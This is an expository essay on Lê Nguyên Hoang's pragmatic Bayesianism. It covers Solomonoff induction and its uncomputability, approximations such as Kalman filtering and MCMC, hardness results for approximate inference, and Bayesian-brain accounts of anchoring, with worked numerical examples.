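# Lê Nguyên Hoang's pragmatic Bayesianism: approximating ideal inference with limited computation

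## The ideal: Bayes' rule applied to every computable theory

Bayesianism is the view that a reasoner should assign each theory or event a probability and revise it by the laws of probability as data come in. This probability, called a credence, is the degree to which the reasoner believes the theory or expects the event. The mathematician Lê Nguyên Hoang distinguishes two forms of the view. Pure Bayesianism is strict obedience to the laws of probability, and its complete form is Solomonoff induction, a method of prediction that takes into account every theory a computer program could express. Pragmatic Bayesianism is the attempt to approximate pure Bayesianism with limited time, memory and data.

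According to the publisher's page for *The Equation of Knowledge*, Hoang wrote a doctoral thesis on Bayesian game theory in Montréal, was a postdoctoral researcher at MIT and became a science communicator at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne, in 2016. Hoang also runs Science4All, a French-language YouTube channel. *The Equation of Knowledge* came out in French in 2018 as *La formule du savoir* and in English in 2020. The publisher's table of contents divides it into pure Bayesianism (128 pages), applied Bayesianism (117), pragmatic Bayesianism (126) and "Beyond Bayesianism" (61).

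*The Equation of Knowledge* covers a wide range of topics. "We explain logarithms, contraposition, p-values, Solomonoff complexity, and neural networks," Hoang writes. The probabilist David Aldous (2020) quotes this passage in a review of the book, then objects that the treatment of each topic is superficial and that many of the links to Bayes look strained. The book's core argument is narrower. The outline below follows the chapter-by-chapter summary that Hoang posted on the forum LessWrong in 2020.

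### Theories as bettors

Hoang writes Bayes' rule with the denominator spelled out:

P(T|D) = P(D|T)P(T) / [P(D|T)P(T) + Σ P(D|A)P(A)]

The sum runs over every rival theory A. P(T) is the prior, the credence in theory T before the data D arrive, and P(T|D) is the posterior, the credence afterwards. P(D|T) is the probability of the data if T is true. Hoang compares each theory to a bettor and P(D|T) to its bet on what happened. The denominator is the average bet, with each theory weighted by its prior. A theory gains credence if it bet more than the average and loses credence if it bet less.

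A theory can therefore gain credence even if it gave the data a low probability, provided its rivals gave a lower one. Suppose two theories start at 1/2 each, and the data had a probability of 1% under the first and 0.1% under the second. The first theory rises to 10/11. Hoang concludes that nobody can assess a theory on its own, because its credence depends on the alternatives. Its credence also depends on its prior. If a theory starts at one in a million and gives the data a thousand times the probability its rivals do, it ends up near one in a thousand. This is how Hoang reads Carl Sagan's remark that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence.

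Bayes' rule leaves open which theories should compete and how much credence each should have at the start. Solomonoff induction answers both questions.

### Solomonoff induction

Bayes' rule can evaluate a theory only if the theory assigns a probability to every possible set of data, since otherwise P(D|T) would be undefined for some data. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff, the founder of algorithmic information theory, added the requirement that some program be able to compute these probabilities. In Hoang's account, the rest of Solomonoff's theory follows from that requirement.

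To make this exact, we can write all data as a string of 0s and 1s. A theory is a function μ that gives every finite string x a probability. The empty string has probability 1, and μ(x0) + μ(x1) = μ(x), so a string's probability is split between its two possible continuations. The theory is computable if a program can output μ(x) for any x. Programs are finite strings, so there are only countably many computable theories. A reasoner can therefore give each one a positive credence without the total going above 1. These credences cannot all be equal, because infinitely many equal positive credences would add up to more than 1.

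Solomonoff gives each theory μ a prior weight of 2^−K(μ), where K(μ) is the number of bits in the shortest program for μ. A theory with a ten-bit program starts at 1/1024, and each further bit halves the weight. (The weights add up to at most 1 as long as no valid program is the beginning of another.) *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (Rathmanner and Hutter, 2011) presents this prior as a way to reconcile Epicurus's advice to keep every theory that fits the observations with William of Ockham's preference for the simplest. It also describes a second route to the same predictor, in which a computer receives random bits from a fair coin as its input. The tosses spell out any given n-bit program with probability 2^−n, and the probability that the computer's output begins with a string x equals, up to a constant factor, the credence that Solomonoff's weighting gives to x.

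The reasoner forecasts with the weighted average over all theories, ξ(x) = Σ 2^−K(μ) μ(x). After seeing x, it gives probability ξ(xa)/ξ(x) to the next symbol being a. By Bayes' rule, this is the average of the theories' forecasts, each weighted by the theory's posterior probability.

### Three theories about a coin

This example uses only three theories about a coin, with invented program lengths: "fair coin" (2 bits), "always heads" (3 bits) and "alternating, starting with heads" (4 bits). Their weights are 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The coin then lands heads four times. The probability of this outcome is 1/16 under "fair coin", 1 under "always heads" and 0 under "alternating". Multiplying each theory's weight by this probability gives 1/64, 8/64 and 0. Dividing by the total of 9/64 gives posteriors of 1/9, 8/9 and 0. The probability that the next toss is heads is 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/2) = 17/18.

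| Tosses so far | Fair coin | Always heads | Alternating | Next toss is heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 4/7 | 2/7 | 1/7 | 5/7 |
| H | 2/5 | 2/5 | 1/5 | 3/5 |
| HH | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 5/6 |
| HHH | 1/5 | 4/5 | 0 | 9/10 |
| HHHH | 1/9 | 8/9 | 0 | 17/18 |
| HHHHT | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

After the first head, the probability of heads on the next toss falls from 5/7 to 3/5, because "alternating" forecasts a head on the first toss and a tail on the second. Each further head raises the credence of "always heads", until a single tail reduces it to zero, because that theory gave tails a probability of zero. Bayes' rule multiplies a theory's credence by the probability it gave to what happened, so no later run of heads can raise the credence again. "Fair coin" then has all the credence, and the probability of heads falls to 1/2.

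The last row shows certainty because the list of theories is so short. Full Solomonoff induction also includes "heads 80% of the time", "heads except on the fifth toss" and every other computable pattern, at smaller weights, and these would have some of the credence after the tail.

The program lengths depend on the programming language. A second language might need only 2 bits for "alternating" and 4 for "fair coin". After one head, a reasoner who uses it would give another head a probability of 9/26, or about 35%, where the first reasoner gave 60%. The two reasoners therefore expect opposite results on the next toss, even though they saw the same first toss and applied the same rule.

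Defenders reply that a program of fixed length can translate one language into another, so program lengths in the two languages differ by at most a constant. Rathmanner and Hutter call the prior "completely objective" for this reason. The philosopher Tom Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, points out that the constant guarantees little, because for any given sequence one can choose two languages that give it probabilities differing by an arbitrarily large ratio. If the data come from a computable source, reasoners using either language almost surely converge on the right forecasts eventually, but with little data their forecasts can differ because each language gives them a different prior.

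### How much error the ideal allows

The method's main attraction is that its predictions converge to the true probabilities, provided that some computable distribution μ generates the data. The error at each step is the difference between Solomonoff's probability for the next symbol and the true one. Rathmanner and Hutter give Solomonoff's result that the expected sum of the squared errors, over infinitely many predictions, is less than K(μ) ln 2 plus a constant. For a source whose shortest program is 1,000 bits long, that is about 693 plus the constant. Because the total is finite, the expected squared errors must shrink towards zero.

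The result requires the source to be computable, but the observations need not be independent and the source's behavior can change over time. Because the result limits only the total error, it gives no time by which the errors must have become small, and for a complicated source this may take long.

The coin illustrates a simpler version of the bound, which applies to sources without randomness. If the coin always lands heads, the reasoner assigns tails successive probabilities of 2/7, 2/5, 1/6, 1/10, 1/18 and so on. These add up to about 1.07, well below the bound of 3 ln 2 ≈ 2.08 for a three-bit theory.

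This works because the mixture ξ contains each theory μ with some weight w, so ξ(x) is at least w × μ(x) for every string x. A forecaster's log loss is −log₂ of the probability that it gave to what happened, which is zero for certainty in the right answer and one bit for a probability of 1/2. Taking logarithms of the inequality shows that the mixture's total loss can exceed that of μ by at most log₂(1/w), which is n bits for an n-bit theory. Sterkenburg stresses that this second bound holds on every sequence, so it applies even in a world that no program could generate.

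Sterkenburg also uses the derivation against a common reading of Solomonoff. The proof needs every theory to have a positive weight, but it doesn't use the fact that simpler theories have larger weights. Ockham's razor determines which theories the mixture can learn with few errors, but the mixture would still be guaranteed to learn them eventually under quite different positive weights.

### Dutch books, Cox and Wald

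In *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb's paradox* (2020), a paper on decision theory, Hoang defends Bayesianism's use of the laws of probability as a standard for belief by citing several desirable properties, some of which are provably unique to Bayesianism. Hoang names resistance to Dutch books, compatibility with logic, and statistical admissibility, but grants that no single canonical property seems to identify the good learning algorithms.

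A Dutch book is a set of bets that a reasoner regards as fair but that together guarantee a loss. Someone with a credence of 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain will pay 60 cents for a ticket worth €1 if it rains, and 60 cents for another worth €1 if it stays dry. The two tickets cost €1.20 and pay back €1 in any weather. Credences that obey the laws of probability never allow a Dutch book. Paul Teller and Brian Skyrms, whom Hoang cites, extended the argument to changes of belief. If a reasoner plans to revise credences in a way that departs from Bayes' rule, a bookmaker who knows the plan in advance can exploit it.

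All of this assumes that credences determine the prices at which people will bet. Rathmanner and Hutter repeat the objection that credences often do not. A bluffing poker player, for example, has good reason to bet an amount that does not match the strength of the hand. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* introduces Dutch books as "an attempted foundation".

In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox proved a theorem that relies on assumptions about degrees of belief instead of bets. Cox's theorem assumes that a degree of belief is a single real number. It also assumes that the belief in "not B" is a twice-differentiable function of the belief in B, and that the belief in "B and C" is a twice-differentiable function of the belief in B and the belief in C given B. Cox showed that such degrees of belief follow the rules of probability, after rescaling if necessary. *Bayesian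 probability theory as extended logic* presents the physicist E. T. Jaynes's stronger conclusion that probability theory is the only viable extension of propositional logic to degrees of certainty.

The first assumption of Cox's theorem is that a degree of belief is a single number. A person who can say only that the chance of rain lies between 20% and 60% has no such number, so the theorem does not apply to their belief. Weisberg's *Varieties of Bayesianism* includes such indeterminate probabilities among the alternatives to the standard Bayesian approach.

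The third argument comes from statistics. A method is inadmissible if some other method does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in at least one. Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s that, under mild assumptions, every admissible method is Bayesian for some prior, or a limit of such methods. The theorem assumes a given list of possible states, a given loss for each mistake, and average loss as the measure of performance. Some admissible methods are very bad. A statistician who announces "this coin lands heads 70% of the time" without looking at a single toss is using an admissible method, because no other method can do better if the true figure is 70%. This method is also Bayesian, with a prior that assigns probability 1 to the 70% figure.

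These results support the laws of probability but leave the starting credences free, so none of them singles out Solomonoff's prior. Hoang accordingly describes Bayesianism as a large family of epistemologies, one for each prior. Choosing Solomonoff induction from that family requires a separate judgment that a reasoner should take every computable theory seriously and favor the ones with short programs. Many Bayesians do not make this judgment. On what Sterkenburg calls the "Bayesian establishment view", a prior expresses assumptions that nobody can justify in an absolute sense, and no prior is universal.

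### Why no program can carry it out

Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, so no program can calculate its forecasts, however long it runs. The shortest proof is a diagonal argument that Sterkenburg adapts from the philosopher Hilary Putnam's 1963 argument against Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic.

No program can do what Solomonoff induction does. Suppose that a program p did. Given any finite string, p would output a probability for each possible next bit, and its forecasts would converge to the truth on every computable sequence. Starting from the empty string, we can build a sequence by running p on the bits so far, appending a bit to which it gives a probability of 1/2 or less (0 if both have exactly 1/2), and repeating this forever. This procedure is itself a program, so the sequence is computable and p's forecasts should converge to the truth on it. But p never gives the correct next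 bit a probability above 1/2. Its logarithmic loss is therefore at least one bit at every step, while the theory that computes the sequence has none, which contradicts the assumption that p's forecasts converge.

Solomonoff's mixture avoids the contradiction because it is not a program. Writing it as a program would require a list of exactly those programs that give a probability for every string. Some programs run forever on certain inputs, and no general procedure can determine which ones do.

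In the 1970s Leonid Levin, a student of Andrey Kolmogorov, made the theory rigorous by widening the class of theories to include these incomplete ones. A program can list the wider class, and it can approximate the mixture's probability for any string from below, with estimates that never fall. Forecasts are harder to approximate because each one is a ratio of two such probabilities. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, worked out how uncomputable the different versions of the theory are. A program can produce estimates of a forecast that converge to the right value, but the next estimate may be worse than the last. Sterkenburg points out that anyone who wants to use a forecast has to stop at some estimate. If a program decides when to stop, the whole procedure is computable and therefore fails on the diagonal sequence.

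The calculation would be impractical even if it were made computable. A reasoner could consider only programs of up to 1,000 bits and stop each one after a fixed number of steps. That calculation is computable, but it involves about 2^1001 candidate programs, far too many for any machine to run. Computer scientists call such a problem intractable. Hoang concludes in the summary that, in practice, "pure Bayesianism is doomed to fail", since neither brains nor machines have the computing power it requires.

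## How a limited reasoner can approximate the ideal

Chapters 14 and 16 to 18 of *The Equation of Knowledge* describe techniques for approximating Bayes' rule that save time or memory, usually with some loss of accuracy. In Chapter 15, Hoang argues that some uncertainty will always remain and discusses how to score forecasts made under it.

### Too many theories to add up

Bayes' rule divides by P(D), the average probability that all the theories give to the data D. To calculate it, a reasoner has to add up the contribution of every theory. Solomonoff's list of theories is infinite, but the sum can be impractical even for much smaller models. Suppose a medical model has 30 diseases, and a patient either has or lacks each one. There are 2^30 combinations, about a billion, and each is a separate theory of the patient's condition. With 100 diseases, a machine that checked a billion combinations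 per second would need about 40 trillion years. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) describes exact inference as intractable because it requires a sum or integral over a space with many dimensions.

A reasoner can save time by considering fewer theories, but someone or something has to find good ones. Hoang argues that people cannot write them by hand for human-level tasks, an argument he takes from Alan Turing's paper on whether machines can think. Turing (1950) guessed that a program able to pass for a person in conversation would need no more than about 10^9 bits, half of what the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* then held. Turing wrote about a thousand digits of program a day, and at that rate sixty people could finish the job in fifty years if they discarded none of their work. He proposed instead to write a simple program that resembled a child's mind, and then to educate it.

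Hoang and Guerraoui (2018), in *Deep Learning Works in Practice. But Does it Work in Theory?*, restate Turing's estimate as a lower bound, meaning that no program much shorter than 10^9 bits could pass the test. Turing gave an upper bound: "I should be surprised if more than 10^9 was required". The case for learning still holds, because it requires only that an adequate program be too long for people to write. Programs that now converse fluently support learning as the practical approach, because their billions of parameters come from training.

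Learning still requires a search for a good program. There are about 2^(10^9) programs of the length Turing had in mind, far too many to try. Machine learning therefore restricts the search to a well-behaved class, such as linear classifiers or neural networks, in which a simple rule can find improvements with little computation. The usual rule is gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that most reduces the error on the data. In its ordinary form, gradient descent produces one good theory rather than a posterior over many, so the reasoner loses the averaging that keeps Solomonoff induction from relying on a single wrong theory.

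### Keeping two numbers in place of a history

A reasoner who keeps every observation needs more storage every day. Chapter 16 deals with this limit, and one of its examples is the Kalman filter, which engineers use to track moving objects from noisy measurements. The filter replaces the whole history of measurements with the current best estimate (the mean) and a measure of its uncertainty (the variance).

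Suppose the filter puts an object at position 10 on a line, with a variance of 4. A sensor whose errors also have a variance of 4 then gives a reading of 14. The filter calculates a "gain", the fraction of the gap between estimate and reading by which it will move:

gain = 4 / (4 + 4) = 1/2

new estimate = 10 + 1/2 × (14 − 10) = 12

new variance = (1 − 1/2) × 4 = 2

The estimate moves halfway because it was exactly as reliable as the sensor. If the sensor next reads 15, the gain is only 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3, because the estimate is now more reliable than the sensor. The new estimate is 13, with a variance of 4/3. Storing 10, 14 and 15 and averaging them would also give 13, so the filter lost nothing by discarding the earlier readings. If the object moves between readings, the filter shifts the mean by the expected movement and increases the variance to allow for unexpected movement.

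The filter applies Bayes' rule exactly if the errors follow bell curves and the movement is linear. In other cases, a mean and a variance can be a poor summary. Suppose an aircraft has turned either left, to position 0, or right, to position 20, with equal probability. The mean is 10 and the variance is 100. A bell curve with those values peaks at 10, where the aircraft certainly is not.

### Sampling from the posterior

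Chapter 17 presents sampling as another way to avoid computing the full sum. A reasoner who can draw theories at random, each with its posterior probability, can estimate the probability of rain tomorrow by averaging the forecasts of the theories drawn. With 100 independent draws, the typical error is at most about 5 percentage points, and with 10,000 draws, at most half a point. These limits are the same whether the full list has a thousand theories or 2^100.

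The difficulty lies in making the draws, since each posterior probability contains P(D). In 1953, Nicholas Metropolis and colleagues published an algorithm that avoids calculating it. The Metropolis algorithm is the simplest kind of Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), a family of methods that sample by a random walk. From the current theory T, the walk proposes a neighboring theory T′ and calculates the ratio of their posteriors:

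P(T′|D) / P(T|D) = P(D|T′)P(T′) / [P(D|T)P(T)]

Both posteriors have the same denominator, P(D), so it cancels when we divide the posterior of T′ by that of T. If this ratio is 1 or more, the walk moves to T′. If it is less than 1, the walk moves with probability equal to the ratio and otherwise stays at T. This version assumes that the walk is as likely to propose T′ from T as T from T′. As long as the walk can reach every theory, the share of time it spends at each one approaches that theory's posterior probability.

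Three theories, A, B and C, are in a row and have posterior weights in the ratio 1:2:4, so their posterior probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7. The walk proposes the left or right neighbor with probability 1/2 each, and stays put if the proposal is off the end of the row or fails the test.

- From A, the walk moves to B with probability 1/2 and otherwise stays.
- From B, it moves to C with probability 1/2. It moves to A with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, because A has half of B's weight. It stays with probability 1/4.
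- From C, it moves to B with probability 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4 and otherwise stays.

If the walk starts at A, it is equally likely to be at A or B after one step. After two steps, the probability of A is 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 3/8. The same method gives 3/8 for B and 1/4 for C.

| Steps taken | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 37.5% | 37.5% | 25% |
| 4 | 22.7% | 32.0% | 45.3% |
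| 10 | 14.7% | 28.7% | 56.6% |
| Target | 14.3% | 28.6% | 57.1% |

When the walk's probabilities match the target, moves between neighbors balance. The probability of being at A and moving to B is 1/7 × 1/2 = 1/14, and the probability of being at B and moving to A is 2/7 × 1/4 = 1/14, so the probabilities don't change.

A short run is biased toward its starting point. After two steps, the walk is at A more than two and a half times as often as it should be, and at C, the most credible theory, less than half as often as it should be. MCMC guarantees the right probabilities only in the limit. Hoang stresses this weakness and suggests that something similar explains some human biases.

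Ten steps are nearly enough in this example, but the walk becomes far slower if B's weight falls from 2 to 0.001. It then leaves A only once in 2,000 steps on average, and half the time it goes straight back. Although C has 80% of the posterior probability, more than three-quarters of 1,000-step runs that start at A never reach it, and nothing in the record of such a run shows that C exists.

Variational methods replace the random walk with a search for the best simple approximation. The user chooses a family of manageable distributions, for example all those that treat the unknowns as independent, and an optimizer looks for the member closest to the posterior. *The Expressiveness of Approximate Inference* gives two conditions for success: the family must contain a good approximation, and the method must find it. Suppose two switches are either both on or both off, with probability 1/2 each.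 No distribution that treats the switches as independent can represent this. Under the usual measure of closeness, the best one puts all its credence on a single case, such as "both on". More computing time reduces MCMC's error, but it would not help here because the error comes from the choice of family.

### Why compact concepts work

People describe the world with words such as "cat" or "money", which leave out nearly every physical detail and still allow good predictions. In Chapter 18, Hoang asks why such abstraction works so well. He bases his answer on two measures from theoretical computer science, both of which start from the shortest program that outputs a given string of data.

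Kolmogorov sophistication measures how much of that program describes structure. We can split a description of the data into a model, which captures the regularities, and a remainder, which picks out these particular data from everything that fits the model. The sophistication is the length of the shortest model for which the model and remainder together are about as long as the shortest program. For example, a million tosses of a coin that lands heads 80% of the time take about 722,000 bits to record even with the best compression. The model is only "independent tosses, 80% heads", so the data are complex but have almost no sophistication. A million zeros are neither complex nor sophisticated.

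Logical depth, which the physicist Charles Bennett introduced, measures time as the number of steps the shortest program needs to produce the data. (A common refinement uses the fastest program among those that are nearly the shortest.) A million zeros are shallow, and so is a random string, because its shortest program contains a copy of the string and prints it. Data are deep if they have a short description that takes a long time to expand into the data.

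Hoang and Guerraoui conjecture that most data from everyday life are deep. One of their examples is a photograph of a cat on a laptop keyboard. A sentence that calls the cat beige, puffy and sad-looking conveys much of what the photograph's millions of pixels contain, but a reader has to do some mental work to picture the scene. Another example is an organism, which develops from its genome through months of biological computation. If the world is like this, a reasoner can save memory by storing short, abstract descriptions, but it needs time to compute the details from them.

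Hoang and Guerraoui use the same conjecture to explain the success of deep learning, which relies on neural networks with many successive layers. Neurons within a layer work in parallel, but each layer has to wait for the one before it, so more layers allow longer chains of steps that must run in sequence. They calculate that, if every efficiently solvable problem could be split into parallel parts, about 30 layers should be enough for inputs of up to a gigabit. Yet networks with over 1,200 layers still showed improvements. The figure of 30 is rough, since the underlying theory describes how running times grow and is little guide to the time needed at any fixed input size. Extra layers may also help for other reasons, such as easier training.

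According to Hoang, abstraction is useful only temporarily. Physical models suggest that the early universe was simple and that the far future will be simple again, so deep descriptions would be of little use in either period.

The explanation remains a conjecture. Hoang and Guerraoui say that the kind of depth they need, which excludes work that machines could do in parallel, has no rigorous definition yet, and that nobody has determined it for real data. Bennett's definition also requires a program to reproduce the data exactly, but the sentence in the cat example fits many different photographs. In his review of *The Equation of Knowledge*, Aldous describes the book's claim about logical depth and abstraction as "of elusive significance".

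### Approximation can be as hard as exact inference

For the hardest problems, an approximate answer is no easier to get than an exact one, although the techniques above assume that it is. The standard results concern Bayesian networks, diagrams of variables linked by arrows, where each variable's probabilities depend directly only on the variables that point to it. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) cites Gregory Cooper's 1990 proof that exact inference in such networks is NP-hard, and Paul Dagum and Michael Luby's 1993 proof of the same for approximate inference. An efficient method for an NP-hard problem would also give an efficient way to solve every problem whose answers are quick to check, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. Finding only the most probable explanation, instead of computing probabilities, is also NP-hard, even approximately.

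Someone who estimates every probability as 1/2 is never wrong by more than 1/2. According to the textbook section *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, guaranteeing an error below 1/2 is already NP-hard.

An example shows why even a crude estimate of a conditional probability can be hard to compute. Take a logical formula with n yes/no variables and set each variable by a fair coin. If some setting makes the formula true, the coins will make it true with probability at least 2^−n. Now add an unrelated fault that occurs with probability 2^−2n, and an alarm that sounds if the formula is true or the fault occurs. If no setting makes the formula true, only the fault can trigger the alarm, so the probability that the coins made the formula true, given that the alarm sounds, is 0. If some setting does, that probability is close to 1, because the fault is so much rarer. A crude estimate would therefore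 be enough to tell whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-hard problem.

In *Bayesian Intractability is not an Ailment that Approximation Can Cure*, Kwisthout, Wareham and van Rooij use such results against cognitive scientists who respond to the intractability of Bayesian inference by saying that the mind approximates it. Their argument applies to pragmatic Bayesianism in general. MCMC converges for the networks in the construction, but for some of them the number of steps must grow beyond any practical limit, unless the common belief that NP-hard problems can't be solved efficiently is wrong.

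Defenders can reply that these proofs concern the worst case. The construction above needs a probability of 2^−2n, and *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference* (Dagum and Luby, 1997) states that its hardness result holds for networks that may contain conditional probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. Structure can also make inference easy. A chain of 100 yes/no variables, each depending only on the one before, has 2^100 combinations, but a program can sum over one variable at a time with about 400 multiplications. *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks* (Kwisthout, 2016) notes that exact inference is tractable if each variable has few possible values and the network has low "tree-width", meaning roughly that it is close to a tree. Researchers know less about which constraints make approximation tractable.

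*Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* points out that, under reasonable assumptions, a program can efficiently sample from some distributions even though it cannot efficiently calculate their probabilities.

*On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) extends the hardness results from beliefs to decisions. Liu considers someone who knows how a signal arises but has no table of its probabilities, such as an investor who understands how a firm's condition, accounts and audit lead to its published report. Suppose a regulator must approve or reject a drug. If the drug is good, approval is worth 10 and rejection 5. If it is bad, approval is worth 2 and rejection 8. A regulator who ignores all test results and always rejects gets at least half of the best possible payoff. Under standard assumptions, Liu's theorem implies that no efficient deterministic method can guarantee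 more than half for every test result and every process that could generate the results, even if only two results are possible.

Liu shows that the regulator can do well on average if the number of possible signals is suitably bounded. The regulator can simulate the process many times, record which drugs led to which results, and choose accordingly. This method is efficient and, with high probability, comes as close as desired to the best average payoff. If the number of signals is unbounded, efficient methods cannot in general improve on ignoring them. Pragmatic Bayesianism may therefore work on problems with suitable structure, but approximation alone does not make Bayes' rule practical everywhere.

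### Neth's dilemma

In *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, Neth (2022) raises a problem that more computing power would not solve. Critics object that Solomonoff induction depends on the choice of programming language, and defenders reply that different choices lead to predictions that converge in the long run. Critics also object that it is uncomputable, and defenders reply that computable methods can approximate it. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because the approximations need not converge with each other.

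Convergence requires that the two reasoners agree on which events have probability zero. All Solomonoff priors agree on this. But Putnam's diagonal argument shows that every computable prior gives probability zero to some computable sequence, and another computable prior may give that sequence a positive probability.

For example, one reasoner might be certain that a coin is fair, while another gives credence 1/2 to "fair" and 1/2 to "always heads". After ten heads in a row, the second reasoner's probability for another head is above 99.9%, while the first reasoner's is still 50%. If the heads continue forever, the two never agree. Neth cites a more general theorem by Michael Nielsen and Rush Stewart. If one prior gives positive probability to an event that the other rules out, it also gives positive probability to the same evidence driving the two towards maximal disagreement.

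Acceptable approximations would converge if they all had to rule out the same sequences. But each would then exclude some computable patterns in advance, and Solomonoff induction is attractive because it excludes none.

A referee suggested to Neth that a reasoner might hold the Solomonoff prior and use the approximations only to calculate and report it. Neth grants that this would avoid the dilemma but doubts that anyone can hold such a prior. It seems plausible that a physical reasoner, whether a person or a machine, can represent and act on only computable priors.

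Neth adds that the argument is not a problem for subjective Bayesians, who already regard a prior as a set of personal assumptions. Hoang, who allows for many priors, can give the same answer, but then pragmatic Bayesianism can't claim to approximate a single universal standard. Some of the ideal's guarantees still hold for a limited list of theories. If two reasoners give positive credence to every theory on the same list and apply Bayes' rule exactly, each expects their forecasts to converge. Each reasoner's total log loss is also still bounded relative to that of any theory on the list. Neither guarantee covers patterns that the list leaves out.

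## Do brains and learning machines approximate Bayes' rule?

Hoang recommends Bayes' rule as a standard for belief, and also argues that brains and successful learning algorithms already approximate it. This could mean that they give roughly the answers that Bayes' rule prescribes, or that they reach their answers by running an approximation of the rule, such as MCMC. In the earlier example, the Kalman filter gave the same answer as averaging the stored readings would have, so nobody could tell from the answer alone which method had produced it.

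Bayes' rule could be the right standard even if people fall well short of it. "Clearly, we humans are not Bayesians," Hoang wrote in a discussion of *The Equation of Knowledge*. He added that powerful AI systems may have systematic biases too, since they won't apply Bayes' rule exactly.

### The Bayesian brain hypothesis

According to the Bayesian brain hypothesis, the brain interprets sensory input by combining it with prior expectations, much as Bayes' rule would. Chapter 19 of *The Equation of Knowledge* cites the hypothesis's use in explaining optical illusions, learning from few examples, and how infants learn.

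On this view, an illusion is a sensible inference in an unusual case. A gray disc that is lighter at the top could be a bump lit from above or a dent lit from below. If bumps and dents are equally common and light comes from above nine times out of ten, Bayes' rule gives the bump a posterior probability of 90%. Most people see a bump, even when the picture is an upside-down photograph of a dent.

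Bayes' rule can also explain how people learn a concept from a handful of examples. Suppose someone hears that 16, 8, 2 and 64 are independent random draws from a hidden set of numbers up to 100. The set might be the 50 even numbers or the 6 powers of two from 2 to 64. Each draw has a probability of 1/50 under "even" and 1/6 under "powers of two", so each one multiplies the odds in favor of "powers of two" by about 8.3. If "even" was a hundred times as credible at the start, it still leads by about 12 to 1 after the first draw, but "powers of two" leads by about 48 to 1 after the fourth. An infant who learned this way would need few examples but also a suitable prior, so this account of learning bears on the debate about nature and nurture.

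Neither example shows how the brain reaches its answer. Hoang connects limited computation with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, automatic judgment (System 1) and slow, deliberate reasoning (System 2). A snap judgment would then correspond to an approximation that takes few steps, and deliberation to taking more steps to get a better one. Hoang goes further and claims that brains probably run algorithms like MCMC and that some biases arise because these algorithms stop too early.

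### Anchoring as a random walk that stops early

Psychologists have tested this idea on anchoring, the tendency of people's estimates to stay close to a number they have just considered. In 1974, Kahneman and Amos Tversky spun a wheel of fortune and asked people whether the number of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number on the wheel. When they then asked for the exact number of countries, people's answers leaned towards the number on the wheel.

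In *Burn-in, bias, and the rationality of anchoring*, Lieder, Griffiths and Goodman used a version of the Metropolis algorithm to study how a reasoner should trade accuracy against time. *Pause before action* describes each step in their model as a small change to the person's current estimate.

Suppose each step removes, on average, a tenth of the remaining distance to the right answer, and a person expects to start 20 units away. The person loses one point for each unit of error. If each step also deducts half a point, the person should stop after 14 steps, about 4.6 units short of the answer. If each step deducts a full point, the person should stop after 7, about 9.6 units short. Stopping early leaves a predictable bias, but it is the best use of the person's time.

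In *Empirical evidence for resource-rational anchoring and adjustment*, Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues (2018) tested whether people adjust less when taking longer is penalized. They recruited 30 people online and excluded six who had misunderstood the task. The remaining 24 predicted when a commuter would get on a bus, based on the timetable, the commuter's arrival at the stop and the bus's departure times on ten earlier days. Each participant made 20 predictions under each of four payment schemes, which deducted either 0 or 30 points per second and either 0 or 10 points per unit of error.

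Lieder and colleagues then estimated how much of the distance from the initial guess to the correct time people covered on average:

| | No charge for errors | Charge for errors |
|---|---|---|
| No charge for time | 43.6% | 57.8% |
| Charge for time | 19.6% | 42.5% |

The charge for time reduced the adjustment from 50.7% to 31.0%, and the charge for errors raised it from 31.6% to 50.1%, with each figure averaged over the other charge.

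The differences between the payment schemes are better evidence than the percentages, because bus delays were partly random and even a perfect forecaster would have scored below 100%. The researchers also had to infer the participants' initial guess, a delay of about 7.5 minutes, from their answers. In a second experiment, the researchers supplied the initial guess and again found that people adjusted less when time was costly and more when errors were costly. But many theories would predict worse answers from people in a hurry, so the experiments support a trade-off between time and accuracy more firmly than they support MCMC.

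*Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, by Röseler, Incerti and colleagues, found no evidence that people adjust in a single direction from an anchor, as the traditional explanation assumes. This is less damaging to the Metropolis model, because a random walk can step back towards the anchor. On average, though, the walk should still drift towards the more probable values.

*Understanding learning through uncertainty and bias* uses a sampling model to derive two biases from the same shortage of samples. If an experimenter supplies the starting point, the model's estimates stay close to it. If the model starts from its own previous belief, it tends to repeat its last prediction.

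### A prior for every answer

Critics object that Bayesian explanations of behavior are too easy to construct, because a suitable prior can make almost any answer look rational. Sterkenburg cites a 2001 paper by Max Albert for the claim that any conclusion can be reconstructed afterwards as the result of a Bayesian inference. Suppose a coin is either fair or always lands heads, and it lands heads three times. If someone then gives "fair" a credence of 1/2, a prior of 8/9 for "fair" explains it, and a credence of 9/10 is explained by a prior of 72/73. Every answer short of certainty fits some prior, so a single answer can't test whether the person used Bayes' rule.

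In *Resource-rational analysis*, Lieder and Griffiths (2020) propose understanding human thinking as the best use of limited computational resources. This approach allows a reply because it ties people's errors to penalties that an experimenter can vary. In the bus experiment, the researchers chose the examples from which participants learned, and their theory predicted the direction in which each penalty would shift the answers, so a shift in the opposite direction would have counted against the theory.

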